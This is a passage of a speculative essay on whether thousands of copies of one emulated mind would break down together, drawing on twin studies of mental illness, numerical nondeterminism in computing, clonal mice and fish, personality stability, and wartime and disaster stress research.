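These averages may combine very different rates for different kinds of patient. In a sample from two London hospitals, concordance was 55% when the delusions and hallucinations came with disorganised symptoms, such as incoherent speech or inappropriate emotion, and under 10% when they didn't. (A co-twin counted only if he or she had the same combination of symptoms.) The result is provisional, because the association between disorganised symptoms and concordance was not statistically significant after correction for the number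 of symptom groups tested. If it holds up, psychosis might recur in many copies of one template but in very few copies of another with the same diagnosis.

Genetic data also suggest that concordance varies between pairs. Song, Pasman and colleagues (2024), in *Polygenic Risk Scores and Twin Concordance for Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder*, scored Swedish twins by adding up the small effects of many common genetic variants. Twins with higher scores were more likely to have an ill co-twin. An owner could calculate the same score before choosing whom to scan, but choosing someone with a low score would only make shared illness less likely.

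### Bipolar disorder and depression

Published concordances for bipolar disorder in identical twins range from about 33% to 75%, partly because some researchers also count co-twins with other mood disorders. Heritability estimates also vary. *The heritability of bipolar affective disorder* estimates 85% from 67 pairs of twins, while *A population-based heritability estimate of bipolar disorder* (2019) estimates 60% from Swedish registers with 804 affected twins and over 91,000 unaffected ones. If 1% of people develop the disorder, the threshold model gives a concordance of about 45% for the older estimate and 19% for the newer one.

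Major depression is much more common than schizophrenia and less heritable. *A Swedish National Twin Study of Lifetime Major Depression* interviewed 42,161 twins by telephone, including 15,493 complete pairs. About 19.5% had had major depression at some point, and the heritability was 38%. From these figures, the threshold model gives a concordance of about 37%, almost the same as for schizophrenia. But a depressed person's identical twin has only about twice the ordinary risk. The concordance is high mainly because depression is common, and copies of almost anybody would run some risk of it.

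Observed concordance may be a little higher. *McGuffin Et Al Kinship Twin Depression Study*, a set of online study notes, gives 46% for identical twins and 20% for fraternal twins. Diagnosis is also unreliable, since people forget past episodes or describe them differently between interviews. Kendler, Neale and Kessler (1993) used two assessments of the same women to allow for such errors, and their estimate of heritability rose to about 70%. More than half of the apparent effect of the environment was measurement error. At the Swedish rate of depression, a heritability of 70% would imply a concordance of about 56%.

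None of these rates measures how often people break down in the sense of a lasting loss of function. Many people who have an episode of major depression, for example, recover and go back to work.

### Objections to twin studies

Critics of twin studies usually attack the assumption that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar surroundings. Identical twins report more often than fraternal twins that their parents dressed and treated them alike. If such treatment affects mental health, researchers will attribute some of the effects of upbringing to genes.

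*A Swedish National Twin Study of Lifetime Major Depression* tested this. Twins who had lived together longer or were in contact more often were no more alike in whether they had been depressed. Twins who met more often were slightly more alike, but this explained only 0.2% of the variation in resemblance. The test is rather crude because it measures how much time twins spent together, not how other people treated them.

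Adoption studies avoid the problem because the child's genes and upbringing come from different parents. Henriksen and colleagues cite studies in which children of mothers with schizophrenia had the same risk of the illness whether their mothers or adoptive parents raised them. But heritability estimates for psychotic disorders are about 60% in family and adoption studies, compared with 80% in twin studies. Cardno and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may come from new mutations. Identical twins share these mutations if they arise before the embryo divides, but other relatives don't.

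This dispute matters less for copies than for genetics. Copies have the template's upbringing as well as its genes, so if identical twins fall ill together because their parents treated them alike, that is also a reason to expect copies to fall ill together. Henriksen and colleagues accept the concordance rates but dispute the explanation for them.

A more relevant objection is that the standard model adds the effects of genes and circumstances as if they acted independently. In a Finnish adoption study, a badly disturbed adoptive family predicted schizophrenia and related disorders in children whose biological mothers had schizophrenia, but not in other adopted children. Harsh conditions might likewise have little effect on the copies of one person but cause most copies of another to break down. An owner who tested a working environment on copies of a resilient person would learn little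 about how it would affect copies of a vulnerable one.

Heritability also depends on how much people's circumstances vary. If all Danes led nearly identical lives, genes would account for more of the remaining differences between them, so the heritability of schizophrenia would rise. We therefore can't apply the Danish estimate directly to thousands of copies doing the same job in the same virtual office.

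### Healthy people who carry the risk

Studies of the children of identical twins, in pairs where only one twin has schizophrenia, suggest that a healthy person can carry as much inherited risk as a patient. An owner would presumably choose a healthy person to scan, but that person could still carry this risk.

Identical twins pass on the same genes, so if the well twin carries the inherited risk of schizophrenia without showing it, that twin's children should develop the illness as often as the ill twin's children, and less often if the well twin never had the risk. *Detection of Morphological Abnormalities in Schizophrenia* (Priol, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gottesman and Bertelsen found a risk of 16.8% among the children of ill identical twins and 17.4% among the children of their well co-twins. With fraternal twins, the ill twin's children had the higher risk, as expected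 if the two had inherited different genes.

Kringlen and Cramer also found no significant difference between the children of ill and well identical twins. These studies were small, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

Suppose somebody scans the healthy twin at 50. Every copy will have the same inherited risk as the sister with schizophrenia. The copies will also have whatever in the healthy twin's brain has protected her so far, so they may well be less likely to fall ill than her sister was. But they won't have the husband or the doctor who helped keep her healthy.

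### The Genain quadruplets

The closest human example of several copies of one mind is a set of identical quadruplets born in Michigan in 1930. All four sisters developed schizophrenia by their mid-twenties. Psychiatrists at the US National Institute of Mental Health began studying them in 1955 and gave them the pseudonym Genain.

The four had the same diagnosis but very different lives. Hester had the most severe illness and remained badly disabled. Myra did best: she held a job, married and had children. Nora and Iris were in between. If four copies of one worker fared as the sisters did, they would all have the same illness, but one might still be able to work.

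The case became famous because all four sisters were ill. Quadruplets with only one ill sister would have attracted much less attention, so we can't tell from the Genains how often identical quadruplets fall ill together. The sisters also grew up with the same abusive father, and nobody can separate his effect from that of their genes, though copies of one sister would have shared both.

### From twins to copies

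Two copies are more alike at the start than any pair of twins. Identical twins may differ even in the womb, where one sometimes receives more blood than the other. Imamura and colleagues describe other differences, such as mutations in only one twin and chemical changes that affect which genes are active, though researchers have not firmly linked any of them to schizophrenia. Twins then have separate infections, head injuries, friendships and memories. Copies share the effects of all these up to the moment the owner saved the template.

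Twin researchers group all the differences within a pair, along with errors of diagnosis, under the non-shared environment. If a shared upbringing has no effect, this category accounts for 21% of the variation in liability in the Danish study. Some of that 21% would already be fixed in a template saved at age 35, so its copies would share it. If they shared half of it, the correlation between two copies' liabilities would rise from 0.79 to about 0.9. For a disorder that affects 1% of people, the concordance would rise from 36% to about 53%. Nobody knows the true share, but copies would probably fall ill together more often than twins do.

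A template who is still well at 35 has already lived through many of the years in which schizophrenia usually begins, which lowers the chance that any of the copies will develop it. But if the template turns out to be vulnerable after all, the copies will still be just as alike.

Concordance is also an average over pairs, but an owner with 10,000 copies of one person needs to know that person's risk. The threshold model can give a rough estimate. Suppose that the template fixes all the factors behind the 0.79 correlation, and that everything else varies by chance, independently for each copy. For a disorder with a lifetime risk of 1%, almost none of the copies of an average person would ever fall ill. If the person's fixed liability were two standard deviations above average, about 12% of the copies would. At three standard deviations, about 77% would. Only about one person in 740 is at least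 that vulnerable, so an owner choosing at random would rarely pick one.

These are lifetime figures, so they don't indicate when the copies would fall ill. However, identical twins who both develop schizophrenia tend to do so at similar ages. *The genetic basis of onset age in schizophrenia* reports a correlation of about 0.68 between their ages at onset.

How much twins understate the risk to copies depends on when the differences between twins arise. In Denmark, about two-thirds of the identical co-twins of people with schizophrenia did not develop it. If events in the womb or in childhood mostly determined who fell ill, copies made at 35 would share the same outcome, good or bad, and would be far more alike than twins are. If the illness depended mostly on adult experience, as when only one twin goes to war, or on chance changes in the adult brain, many copies of a vulnerable person would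 stay well while others fell ill.

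## How quickly copies of one mind would diverge

Unlike identical twins, two new copies have no history of separate experiences. They should become less likely to break down together as they diverge, but some differences would appear much sooner than others. Two copies of the bookkeeper would have different neurons firing within a second of starting work and different memories by lunchtime, but quite possibly the same temperament ten years later. Differences in momentary brain state, memory and lasting disposition would protect them from a simultaneous breakdown to different degrees.

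### Copies in lockstep

Copies need not diverge. A deterministic computer given the same state and input always moves to the same next state. In a paper on whether duplicating a brain duplicates its experiences, Bostrom imagines two such computers running identical programs, each simulating a mind and its virtual world. He writes that they "will evolve in exact lockstep". The virtual world has to be part of the program, because a mind that interacted with the outside world would soon receive input that its copy did not.

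If one lockstep copy broke down, the others would break down at the same step of the computation. But an owner would have little reason to run 10,000 of them, because they would all do the same work. He might run two or three and compare their results to catch hardware faults.

Bostrom argues that identical copies would each have their own stream of experience rather than share one, partly because torturing someone would be no less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere else. On his view, 10,000 identical breakdowns would involve far more suffering than one.

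Determinism would also let an investigator replay a breakdown. If the owner had recorded everything that reached a copy, the investigator could run it again from the template, watch the same collapse develop, and then change one input at a time to look for the cause. (By Bostrom's argument, every replay that ended in collapse would be another breakdown.)

### Noise, errors and rounding

A faithful emulation would probably include some randomness. Biological synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal, and a program can imitate this by drawing random numbers. But computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. This randomness therefore wouldn't make copies with the same seed diverge. Copies with different seeds would diverge as soon as a synapse passed on a signal in one copy but not in the other.

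A hardware error could make copies diverge even if they shared a seed. A fault in a memory chip might change one stored digit, which would change the voltage of one simulated neuron.

Copies can also diverge when the hardware works perfectly, because computers have limited precision and the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

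*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how much this can matter to a language model. They sent Qwen3-235B the same request, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times and had it write 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each time. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, to zero, so that it always chose the most probable one. The answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

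The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

The cause was the amount of other work on the server. A server handles requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. When the researchers changed the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. Two emulations on shared computers might likewise diverge because one server was busier than the other. Moving a copy to a different type of chip could have the same effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences early in a model's reasoning can lead to different chains of thought and even affect its accuracy.

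Consistent arithmetic is slower. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds for 1,000 requests with the usual software and 42 seconds with the consistent version, which the researchers had not tried very hard to speed up. An owner whose income barely covered the cost of computing would probably accept the divergence.

A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed while it answers, so the 1,000 runs could differ in what they wrote but not in any lasting tendency. But a brain changes as it works, so a small difference between two emulations could in time become permanent.

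### One extra spike

Brains amplify small differences too. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) report that one extra spike in a single neuron, in the part of a rat's cortex that handles whisker signals, produced about 28 further spikes among the neurons it connects to and detectably raised the firing rate of the local network. They calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by a few millivolts independently of any stimulus.

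Neurons also inhibit one another, which keeps the extra spikes from multiplying from 28 to 784 and so on. In the simulated networks of *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011), removing one spike led almost at once to one extra spike elsewhere, so the overall firing rate hardly changed. But the pattern of which neurons fired when diverged exponentially fast from the undisturbed pattern.

Two further simulations come closer to the case of copied minds. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* describes a model of a small piece of cortex in which the random numbers were fixed so that repeated runs would be identical. When one spike was added, the run diverged rapidly from the original, though more slowly than when each run had its own noise. Even a current so weak that it shifted most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond eventually made the runs diverge. *Multi-scale spiking network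 model of human cerebral cortex* describes a similar test on 3.5 million simulated neurons, with the same random seed in both runs. One added spike in a visual area affected every modelled area of the cortex in less than 50 milliseconds. If an emulated brain behaved like these models, a single wrong digit could put two copies in different brain states within a fraction of a second.

Theorists disagree about whether real cortex is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its activity keep growing. According to *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits*, the question has been central to their field for nearly four decades. *The Dynamics of Balanced Spiking Neuronal Networks* concludes that one common type of model network is not chaotic when its input arrives at random. *Between perfectly critical and fully irregular* (2018) also predicts that disturbances die out. In its model, each spike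 triggers slightly less than one further spike on average. If the average were 0.98, a single extra spike would lead to 49 more (0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³ and so on). For typical cortical networks, the paper predicts between 20 and 1,000 further spikes.

This dispute hardly affects copies at work, because copies with different clients, or only different random numbers, constantly receive new disturbances. Their brain states would differ even if each disturbance soon faded.

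However, shared input can make activity in parts of the copies' brains similar again. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice as they touched things with their whiskers. In layer 4, more than 70% of spikes came in brief bursts after a touch, and the response often varied as little from touch to touch as is theoretically possible. Such areas would probably respond in much the same way in two copies that felt the same thing.

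London and colleagues think the cortex copes with its own noise mainly by relying on firing rates, which are much steadier than the timing of single spikes. If they are right, two copies could differ in nearly every spike and still reach the same conclusion about a client's accounts, or feel the same dread. The copies' momentary brain states would therefore diverge almost immediately, but this may make little difference to what they think or feel.

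### Shared and separate memories

Copies with different work would start to form different memories on their first morning. Copies with the same work would take a little longer, until one asked a client a question that the others didn't and the answer slightly changed its job.

The share of a life that two copies have in common shrinks quite slowly. If both start at 35, after one subjective year they share 35 of their 36 years, or 97%. They share 78% after ten years and half after 35 years.

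Separate memories would protect the other copies when the danger comes from something that happened to only one of them. If one copy makes a humiliating mistake, the others won't have the memory of making it to brood on. But new memories don't remove old ones, so if the bookkeeper's weakness comes from something that happened when she was nine, all her copies will still remember it at 80.

### Mice and fish with the same genes

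Lasting disposition is harder to study because nobody can copy an adult animal. The closest substitute is a group of animals with the same genes and almost the same surroundings.

Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* is an annotated version of a 2013 paper by Freund and colleagues. They put 40 inbred female mice, four weeks old, into one large enclosure with several levels, nest boxes and connecting tubes, and left them there for three months. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The researchers used these records to calculate roaming entropy, which is high for a mouse that spreads its time evenly over the enclosure and low for one that keeps to a few spots.

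By the end, the variance between the mice, a measure of how widely they differed, was 22 times what it had been in the first period. This figure exaggerates the change because the researchers added up each mouse's scores over four periods. Even if every mouse had repeated its first score in every period, the gaps between their totals would have grown fourfold, and the variance, which depends on the square of the gaps, would have grown sixteenfold. A mouse's score in the first period did not significantly predict how fast its total rose afterwards, which is better evidence of divergence. The mice seem to have developed new habits as well as keeping old ones.

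Later experiments support this. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* followed 38 mice for 12 weeks and compared their average scores in each three-week block, which avoids the problem of running totals. The differences between mice grew again, as some kept exploring as widely as before while others roamed less and less. In *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*, 18 genetically identical mice in another large enclosure also diverged in their use of space.

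The differences between mice may have a physical basis. In Freund's experiment, the mice that roamed most widely also tended to grow more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The correlation was moderate (0.46), and the experiment can't show which caused which.

Mice that live together may become different because they take on different roles in the group. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) tested the effect of company on the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. They isolated some newborns immediately and kept others in groups of four for one or four weeks before separating them. At seven weeks, they tested 94 fish four times each, measuring how far each swam in five minutes. About 30% of the variation in distance came from consistent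 differences between fish, and time spent in company had no detectable effect on this. The clones varied about as much as fish of a related species that reproduces sexually.

Many of these differences seem to begin before birth. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022) photographed 26 isolated mollies every three seconds, for 11 hours a day, over their first ten weeks. On the first day, consistent differences between fish already accounted for about 65% of the variation in swimming speed. These differences predicted how the fish would behave ten weeks later, and they widened as the fish grew.

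We can learn little about copies from the first-day result, because they all share whatever happened to the original person before birth. The later widening of differences is more relevant, but copies might lack some of its causes. For example, Laskowski and colleagues point out that chemical changes affecting gene activity build up over the lives of human identical twins, and that twins who differ more in these changes also tend to differ more in other ways. Copies that modelled neurons but not genes would not diverge in this way.

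Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, tracked 107 young mollies for four weeks, some of them in water that carried chemical signs of a predator. Those fish swam more slowly on average and stayed closer to shelter, but they differed from one another as much as the fish in clean water did. So their individual differences did not prevent a shared threat from shifting the whole group's behavior.

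Gallagher and colleagues' results partly conflict with the 2022 study. Individual swimming speeds were much less consistent for the first three weeks, and which mother a fish came from explained about 66% of the variation, compared with 6% for differences between individual fish. The researchers suggest that having more mothers and more fish let them better separate the mothers' influence from individuality. If they are right, the earlier study may have overstated how different the clones were as individuals. Copies of one emulated mind would also share a mother's influence.

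All these animals were also young. The mice entered the enclosure at four weeks, and Amazon mollies take about ten weeks to become sexually mature. A developing brain probably changes faster than that of a 35-year-old bookkeeper, so I would treat the animal studies as evidence that genetically identical individuals diverge, but not as a guide to how fast adult copies would.

### How fast an adult's character changes

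For adults, the best evidence comes from testing the same people years apart. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age*, pooled 152 such studies. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else. Over about seven years, the correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.64 at around age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. True stability is probably higher, since people's answers to a questionnaire vary somewhat from day to day even when their character hasn't changed.

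These figures give a rough idea of how fast copies would drift apart. Suppose that, without measurement error, the correlation over seven years is 0.8:

1. Measure a trait as the distance from the population average, in standard deviations. A copy's score after seven subjective years is then 0.8 times the template's score, plus some change of its own.
2. If the copies change independently, the scores of two copies of the same person have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.
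3. The remaining 36% of the variance lies between copies of the same person. Its square root is 0.6, so these copies differ from one another about 60% as widely as people in general do.

After seven years, then, the copies would have noticeably different characters but would still be much more alike than strangers.

The assumption that copies would change independently is doubtful. Some changes in personality come with age, and all the copies would go through those. People who take personality tests also live different lives, while 10,000 copies might do the same job in the same virtual office. Both suggest slower divergence. On the other hand, many people keep the same spouse and occupation for years, which may help keep their characters stable. Copies sent into very different kinds of work could diverge faster.

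### Which differences would protect the copies

Copies can differ in every thought and still share a tendency to break down. One copy of the bookkeeper might be thinking about a florist's unpaid invoices and another about a dentist's payroll when they learn that their owner will delete them. If the news would drive her to despair whatever she was doing, both copies will despair. Their differences would matter more if a breakdown required an unlucky coincidence, such as a serious mistake during a week of bad sleep, but even then the differences might only spread the breakdowns out over time.

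The copies would be protected from a common trigger only if their lasting dispositions diverged. Suppose an event breaks every mind whose resilience is below a certain level, and the template is half a standard deviation below it. New copies would all fail. If resilience changed as fast as personality in the calculation above, and the average copy remained as resilient as the template, about 98% would still fail if the event came after one subjective year, and about 80% if it came after seven.

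The same drift would harm copies of a sturdier person. If the template were half a standard deviation above the critical level, no copies would fail at first, but about 2% would fail after one year and about 20% after seven. Divergence therefore makes the outcome less extreme in both cases.

Nobody has measured how fast resilience of this kind changes. The experiments on spikes and language models can't help, because they concern differences that appear within milliseconds or a few sentences. Personality studies are more useful, but a person's answers to a questionnaire may stay the same while their ability to withstand a shock changes. A better study would compare how the same adults react to similar severe stress several years apart, but this is difficult to arrange, and imposing the stress would be unethical.

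Whatever the rate, only copies that keep running would benefit, because a reset every evening would erase each day's drift.

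## What one stressor does to many minds

The number of copies that would break down after the same bad news depends on how bad the news is and how much the copies differ in what they can bear. Nobody can test this on copies, but wars, disasters and a pandemic have put many people under roughly the same strain, and researchers have counted how many broke down.

### Infantrymen in the Second World War

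The US Army entered the Second World War expecting to prevent breakdowns by screening recruits, much as an owner might choose a calm person to scan. Jones, in *Psychiatric Lessons of War*, reports that examiners rejected about 1.6 million men for mental illness or poor education, 7.6 times the rate in the First World War. But the army still discharged soldiers for psychiatric disorders at 2.4 times the earlier rate. *Twentieth-Century Theories on Combat Motivation and Breakdown* (Wessely, 2006) reports that the army later accepted many of the rejected men, and most made satisfactory soldiers. An owner could probably select better, because he could test copies under real strain instead of relying on a short interview.

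Army psychiatrists turned their attention to the amount of combat. Vineberg (1965), in *Human Factors in Tactical Nuclear Combat*, quotes the two 1946 papers that most influenced their views. In one, Swank and Marchand compared infantrymen from units with low, average and very high casualties. Men in the worst-hit units broke down sooner and had more acute symptoms. Combat exhaustion appeared after 15 to 20 days in some men and 40 to 50 in others. Swank and Marchand concluded that "practically all" infantrymen would develop it if continuous fighting went on long enough.

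*Preventive psychiatry; an epidemiologic approach* (1946), by the psychiatrist John Appel and the statistician Gilbert Beebe, reported that a single offensive in North Africa made psychiatric casualties of only 1–3% of the army's fighting strength. But practically every man in the rifle battalions who was not otherwise disabled eventually became a psychiatric casualty.

Appel had also gone to the front to check that the patients were normal men. In American Heritage's *Serving as a Psychiatrist in World War II*, he describes examining more than a hundred of them near Monte Cassino in Italy. They were truck drivers and clerks with families, and many were sergeants with medals who had fought well for a year or two.

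Vineberg gives two further reasons to think that psychiatric casualties depended on the amount of combat. Across 55 American divisions in Europe, the weekly numbers of psychiatric and wounded patients rose and fell together, with correlations mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. In Sicily, three battalions fought for 18 days without a break. Their battle casualties stayed about level from one six-day period to the next, while their psychiatric casualties kept climbing.

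### How many days a soldier could last

In a later study, Beebe and Appel randomly sampled the records of 1,000 men in the most dangerous infantry jobs in the Mediterranean. They counted a day as combat only if the man's company suffered at least one casualty. Jones reports that they put the average rifleman's breaking point at 88 such days. About one calendar day in eight there was a combat day, so a man took nearly two years to reach 88.

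Few men served that long. By the 50th combat day, nine out of ten had died or left because of wounds, illness, transfer or breakdown. The 88 days is therefore an estimate of how long the average man would have lasted before breaking down if nothing else had removed him. Beebe and Appel projected that 90% would have broken down by day 210. These projections assume that the men who left early were about as resilient as those who stayed, which may not be true.

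The two papers from 1946 also relied on projections. In *World War II*, a chapter of his history of combat stress, the anthropologist David Marlowe reports that both papers extended their curves to a point at which every soldier would have broken down. Popular accounts tend to leave this out. Schultz, writing for the Warfare History Network, says that 98% of the men still alive after 60 days of fierce fighting in Normandy became psychiatric casualties. Beebe and Appel's estimate would put the figure after 60 combat days at less than 50%.

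A soldier's limit also depended heavily on his circumstances. Marlowe reports that psychological casualties ranged from 3% to 54% among units in equivalent combat, and he attributes much of the difference to leadership and trust within the unit. The British army estimated that its riflemen in Italy lasted about 400 combat days, twice as long as Americans. The British attributed this to resting men for four days after at most 12 days at the front, whereas Americans usually stayed there for 20 to 30 days.

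Official attitudes affected the count too. According to Time, the psychiatrist Lothar Kalinowsky argued that Germany had far fewer war neuroses after it stopped paying pensions for them. But Marlowe says that the German army punished breakdown as cowardice and that its doctors gave these patients a physical diagnosis instead, so the low German figures are weak evidence that fewer soldiers broke down.

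Most of these breakdowns were also brief. According to the National WWII Museum's *WWII Post-Traumatic Stress*, 50–70% of patients with combat exhaustion returned to the fighting within three days. Jones reports that doctors could return 70–89% of men to full combat duty if their units had been in combat for four to five and a half months, but only about a third after more than a year. Appel reports that even the worn-out men later functioned normally as civilians. The wartime studies support the claim that nearly everyone has a limit on how much combat they can endure, but passing it seldom meant a lasting loss of the ability to function.

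### Disasters and the pandemic

Far fewer people break down under shorter or milder shocks. Vineberg describes interviews with nearly 1,000 people caught up in more than 70 disasters, including tornadoes, explosions and plane crashes. Panic was rare, and most people behaved sensibly even at the centre of the disaster.

People who behave sensibly on the day can still become ill later, so researchers also follow survivors' distress over time. Some people are never very distressed, some recover, and others remain ill. *A narrative systematic review of changes in mental health symptoms* (Blendermann, Ebalu and colleagues, 2023) summarises this research as showing that resilience is as likely as chronic illness.

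COVID-19 was a stressor on a much larger scale, and early estimates of its effect were alarming. *Longitudinal changes in mental health and the COVID-19 pandemic* (Daly, Sutin and Robinson, 2020) found that mental health problems in Britain had become more common by the spring of 2020. It was one of the better studies because it compared 14,393 adults' answers with their own answers from before the pandemic. But it counted anyone who scored three or more on a 12-question screening test as having a problem, and many people with that score are not ill.

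Most early studies lacked even that comparison. *COVID-19 and mental health in Australia* found no Australian study that had followed the same people from before the pandemic. Researchers either compared their results with earlier surveys of different people or had no earlier figures at all.

The studies that did have earlier measurements gave mixed results. *Scoping review*, which covers children and adolescents, includes 21 studies that measured symptoms such as anxiety and depression before and during the pandemic. Eight found an increase, nine no change and five a decrease, with one study counted twice because it found both an increase and a decrease. Quality of life fell more consistently, in eight of 11 studies. Even among people who already had a mental disorder, the 40 studies in *Mental Health Impact of Early Stages of the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that some groups improved and others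 got worse, depending partly on the diagnosis.

These results count against the idea that a worldwide stressor would make most minds break down at once. But a nurse, a widow and an office worker who enjoyed staying at home had different experiences of the pandemic. An average that hardly changes can also hide large changes in opposite directions, as *Individual changes in stress, depression, anxiety, pathological worry, posttraumatic stress* points out. Changes among copies of one person in the same situation would be less likely to cancel out. Most copies of the bookkeeper would probably improve if lockdown suited her and get worse if it made her wretched.

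### Twins of whom only one went to Vietnam

Soldiers and civilians differ in more than their experience of war, so comparing the two can't show how much harm the war itself did. Comparing identical twins when only one went to war helps solve this problem, because the twins share their genes and upbringing.

*A Twin Study of the Effects of the Vietnam War* (Goldberg, True and colleagues, 1990) examined 2,092 pairs of identical twins who had both served in the US military during the Vietnam era. In 715 pairs, only one twin had served in southeast Asia. When the researchers questioned these pairs in 1987, 16.8% of the twins who had served there had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 5.0% of their brothers. Twins who had seen heavy combat were nine times as likely to have PTSD as brothers who had not served there, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 4.8 to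 17.6.

A shared constitution can't explain that difference. The twins might still have differed before the war, since identical twins don't lead identical lives. *A twin registry study of familial and individual risk factors*, by Koenen, Harley and colleagues, found that men with earlier conduct problems or drug dependence were more likely to experience trauma. If the twin with more of these problems tended to be the one who went to Vietnam, some of his extra risk may have predated the war. That is unlikely to account for a ninefold difference, though.

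A person's constitution also mattered. *A twin study of genetic and environmental contributions to liability* (1993) compared 4,042 pairs of identical and fraternal twins from the same era and found that inheritance had a substantial influence on all 15 PTSD symptoms it examined. Gilbertson (2002) compared the brains of pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had experienced trauma. The more severe the exposed twin's PTSD, the smaller both brothers' hippocampi tended to be. The small hippocampus therefore seems to have been a weakness that predated the trauma, and copies of either brother would share it.

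These pairs are the nearest human equivalent to taking copies from one template and exposing only half of them to a stressor. But we can't infer from Goldberg's result how many copies of one person would fall ill. Like the surveys of mental illness, it doesn't show whether everyone had a similar risk or a vulnerable minority bore most of it. To find out, researchers would need pairs in which both twins saw equally heavy combat. If nearly every twin who fell ill had a twin who also did, copies would probably fall ill together too.

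PTSD is also not the same as a breakdown. *A twin study of the association of post-traumatic stress disorder* (1995) compared twins who had seen combat with brothers who hadn't, and found no significant effect of combat on socioeconomic outcomes. In pairs where only one twin had PTSD, only the difference in unemployment remained significant after adjustment for the men's backgrounds.

### People cut off from their senses

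An experiment on sensory isolation comes closest to testing Dourado's claim that disembodied minds would go insane. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie on a bed wearing goggles that let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cuffs that dulled touch. Most gave up after a few days, and many saw things that weren't there.

Other psychologists suspected that the volunteers were partly doing what they thought the researchers expected. In 1964, Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe left people alone in an ordinary room. Those who had signed a release form and seen a panic button reported more of the typical symptoms of sensory deprivation than those who believed they were in a comparison group.

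Recent experiments suggest that expectation isn't the whole explanation. Daniel, Lovatt and Mason tested 18 people prone to hallucinations and 18 who were not (*Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, 2014). Distorted perceptions and loss of pleasure increased slightly when the participants sat in a secluded office, and further when the researchers also deprived them of light and sound. Both groups were affected, but distorted perceptions increased more in the group prone to hallucinations.

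In *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, Daniel and Mason (2015) repeated the comparison with 46 people and measured how suggestible they were. Suggestibility did not predict how much their odd experiences increased, but proneness to hallucinations and anxiety did. This is some evidence against the expectation theory but doesn't refute it, because even people who aren't especially suggestible may notice what an experiment is about.

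The participants' odd experiences were brief and did not amount to insanity, but the experiments were much too short to test whether isolation causes lasting illness. Longer isolation may be worse. According to *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a few days or weeks with little stimulation or company can bring on depressive symptoms and a loss of motivation, for example in prisoners and hospital patients.

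These results support Dourado only if an emulation's virtual surroundings are poor or stop working. But a brief fault could isolate a fast copy for a long subjective time. Suppose a fault cuts off the bookkeeper's virtual office for one hour while her copies continue to run at 1,000 times human speed. All the copies would simultaneously spend nearly six subjective weeks without sights, sounds or colleagues.

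### Copies with the same limit

Much of the variation in how people respond to stress comes from differences between them. Copies of one person would lack most of those differences, so they would break down at similar levels of stress.

In Beebe and Appel's projection, for example, half of the men break down by day 88 and 90% by day 210. If people's limits follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that lasting twice as long as average is as common as lasting half as long, about 10% would break down by day 37. Now suppose someone scans a man with an average limit and gives all his copies the same exposure. If the template fixed none of the variation in limits, the copies would break down as a mixed group does. The last two columns show what would happen if it fixed half or nine-tenths of that variation.

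| Combat days | Mixed group broken down | Copies, half fixed | Copies, nine-tenths fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6% | 1% | under 1% |
| 60 | 29% | 21% | 4% |
| 88 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 120 | 68% | 74% | 93% |
| 210 | 90% | 97% | over 99% |

The most similar copies would have looked very robust before day 60, but between days 60 and 120 they lose 89% of their original members, compared with 39% for the mixed group.

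The choice of template would matter a great deal. If nine-tenths of the variation were fixed and the man's limit were 168 days instead of 88, only about 6% of his copies would have broken down by day 120, compared with two-thirds of a mixed group. An owner with copies of one person could therefore do much better or much worse than an employer of many different people, depending on whether the stress exceeded that person's limit.

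Nobody knows how much of the variation in breakdown would disappear among copies of one template. Rates differed widely between army units, and the army failed to predict breakdown by screening, which suggests that much of the variation came from outside the men themselves. But copies in one virtual office would share their surroundings too, including any bad manager. They might also be less able to support one another. Wessely writes that military psychiatrists came to see a soldier's small group of comrades as his main protection against breakdown. In an ordinary group, those who are coping can support those who aren't, but ten copies close to the same limit might all need help in the same week.

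An owner could look for the copies' common limit by exposing a few test copies to increasingly severe stress. If ten copies held up under a given stress, that would be good evidence that the other 10,000 would too, whereas the same result in ten soldiers would be weak evidence about an eleventh. To find the limit, however, the owner would have to increase the stress until some of the test copies broke down.

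## Whether breakdown comes at a set age or after a set time

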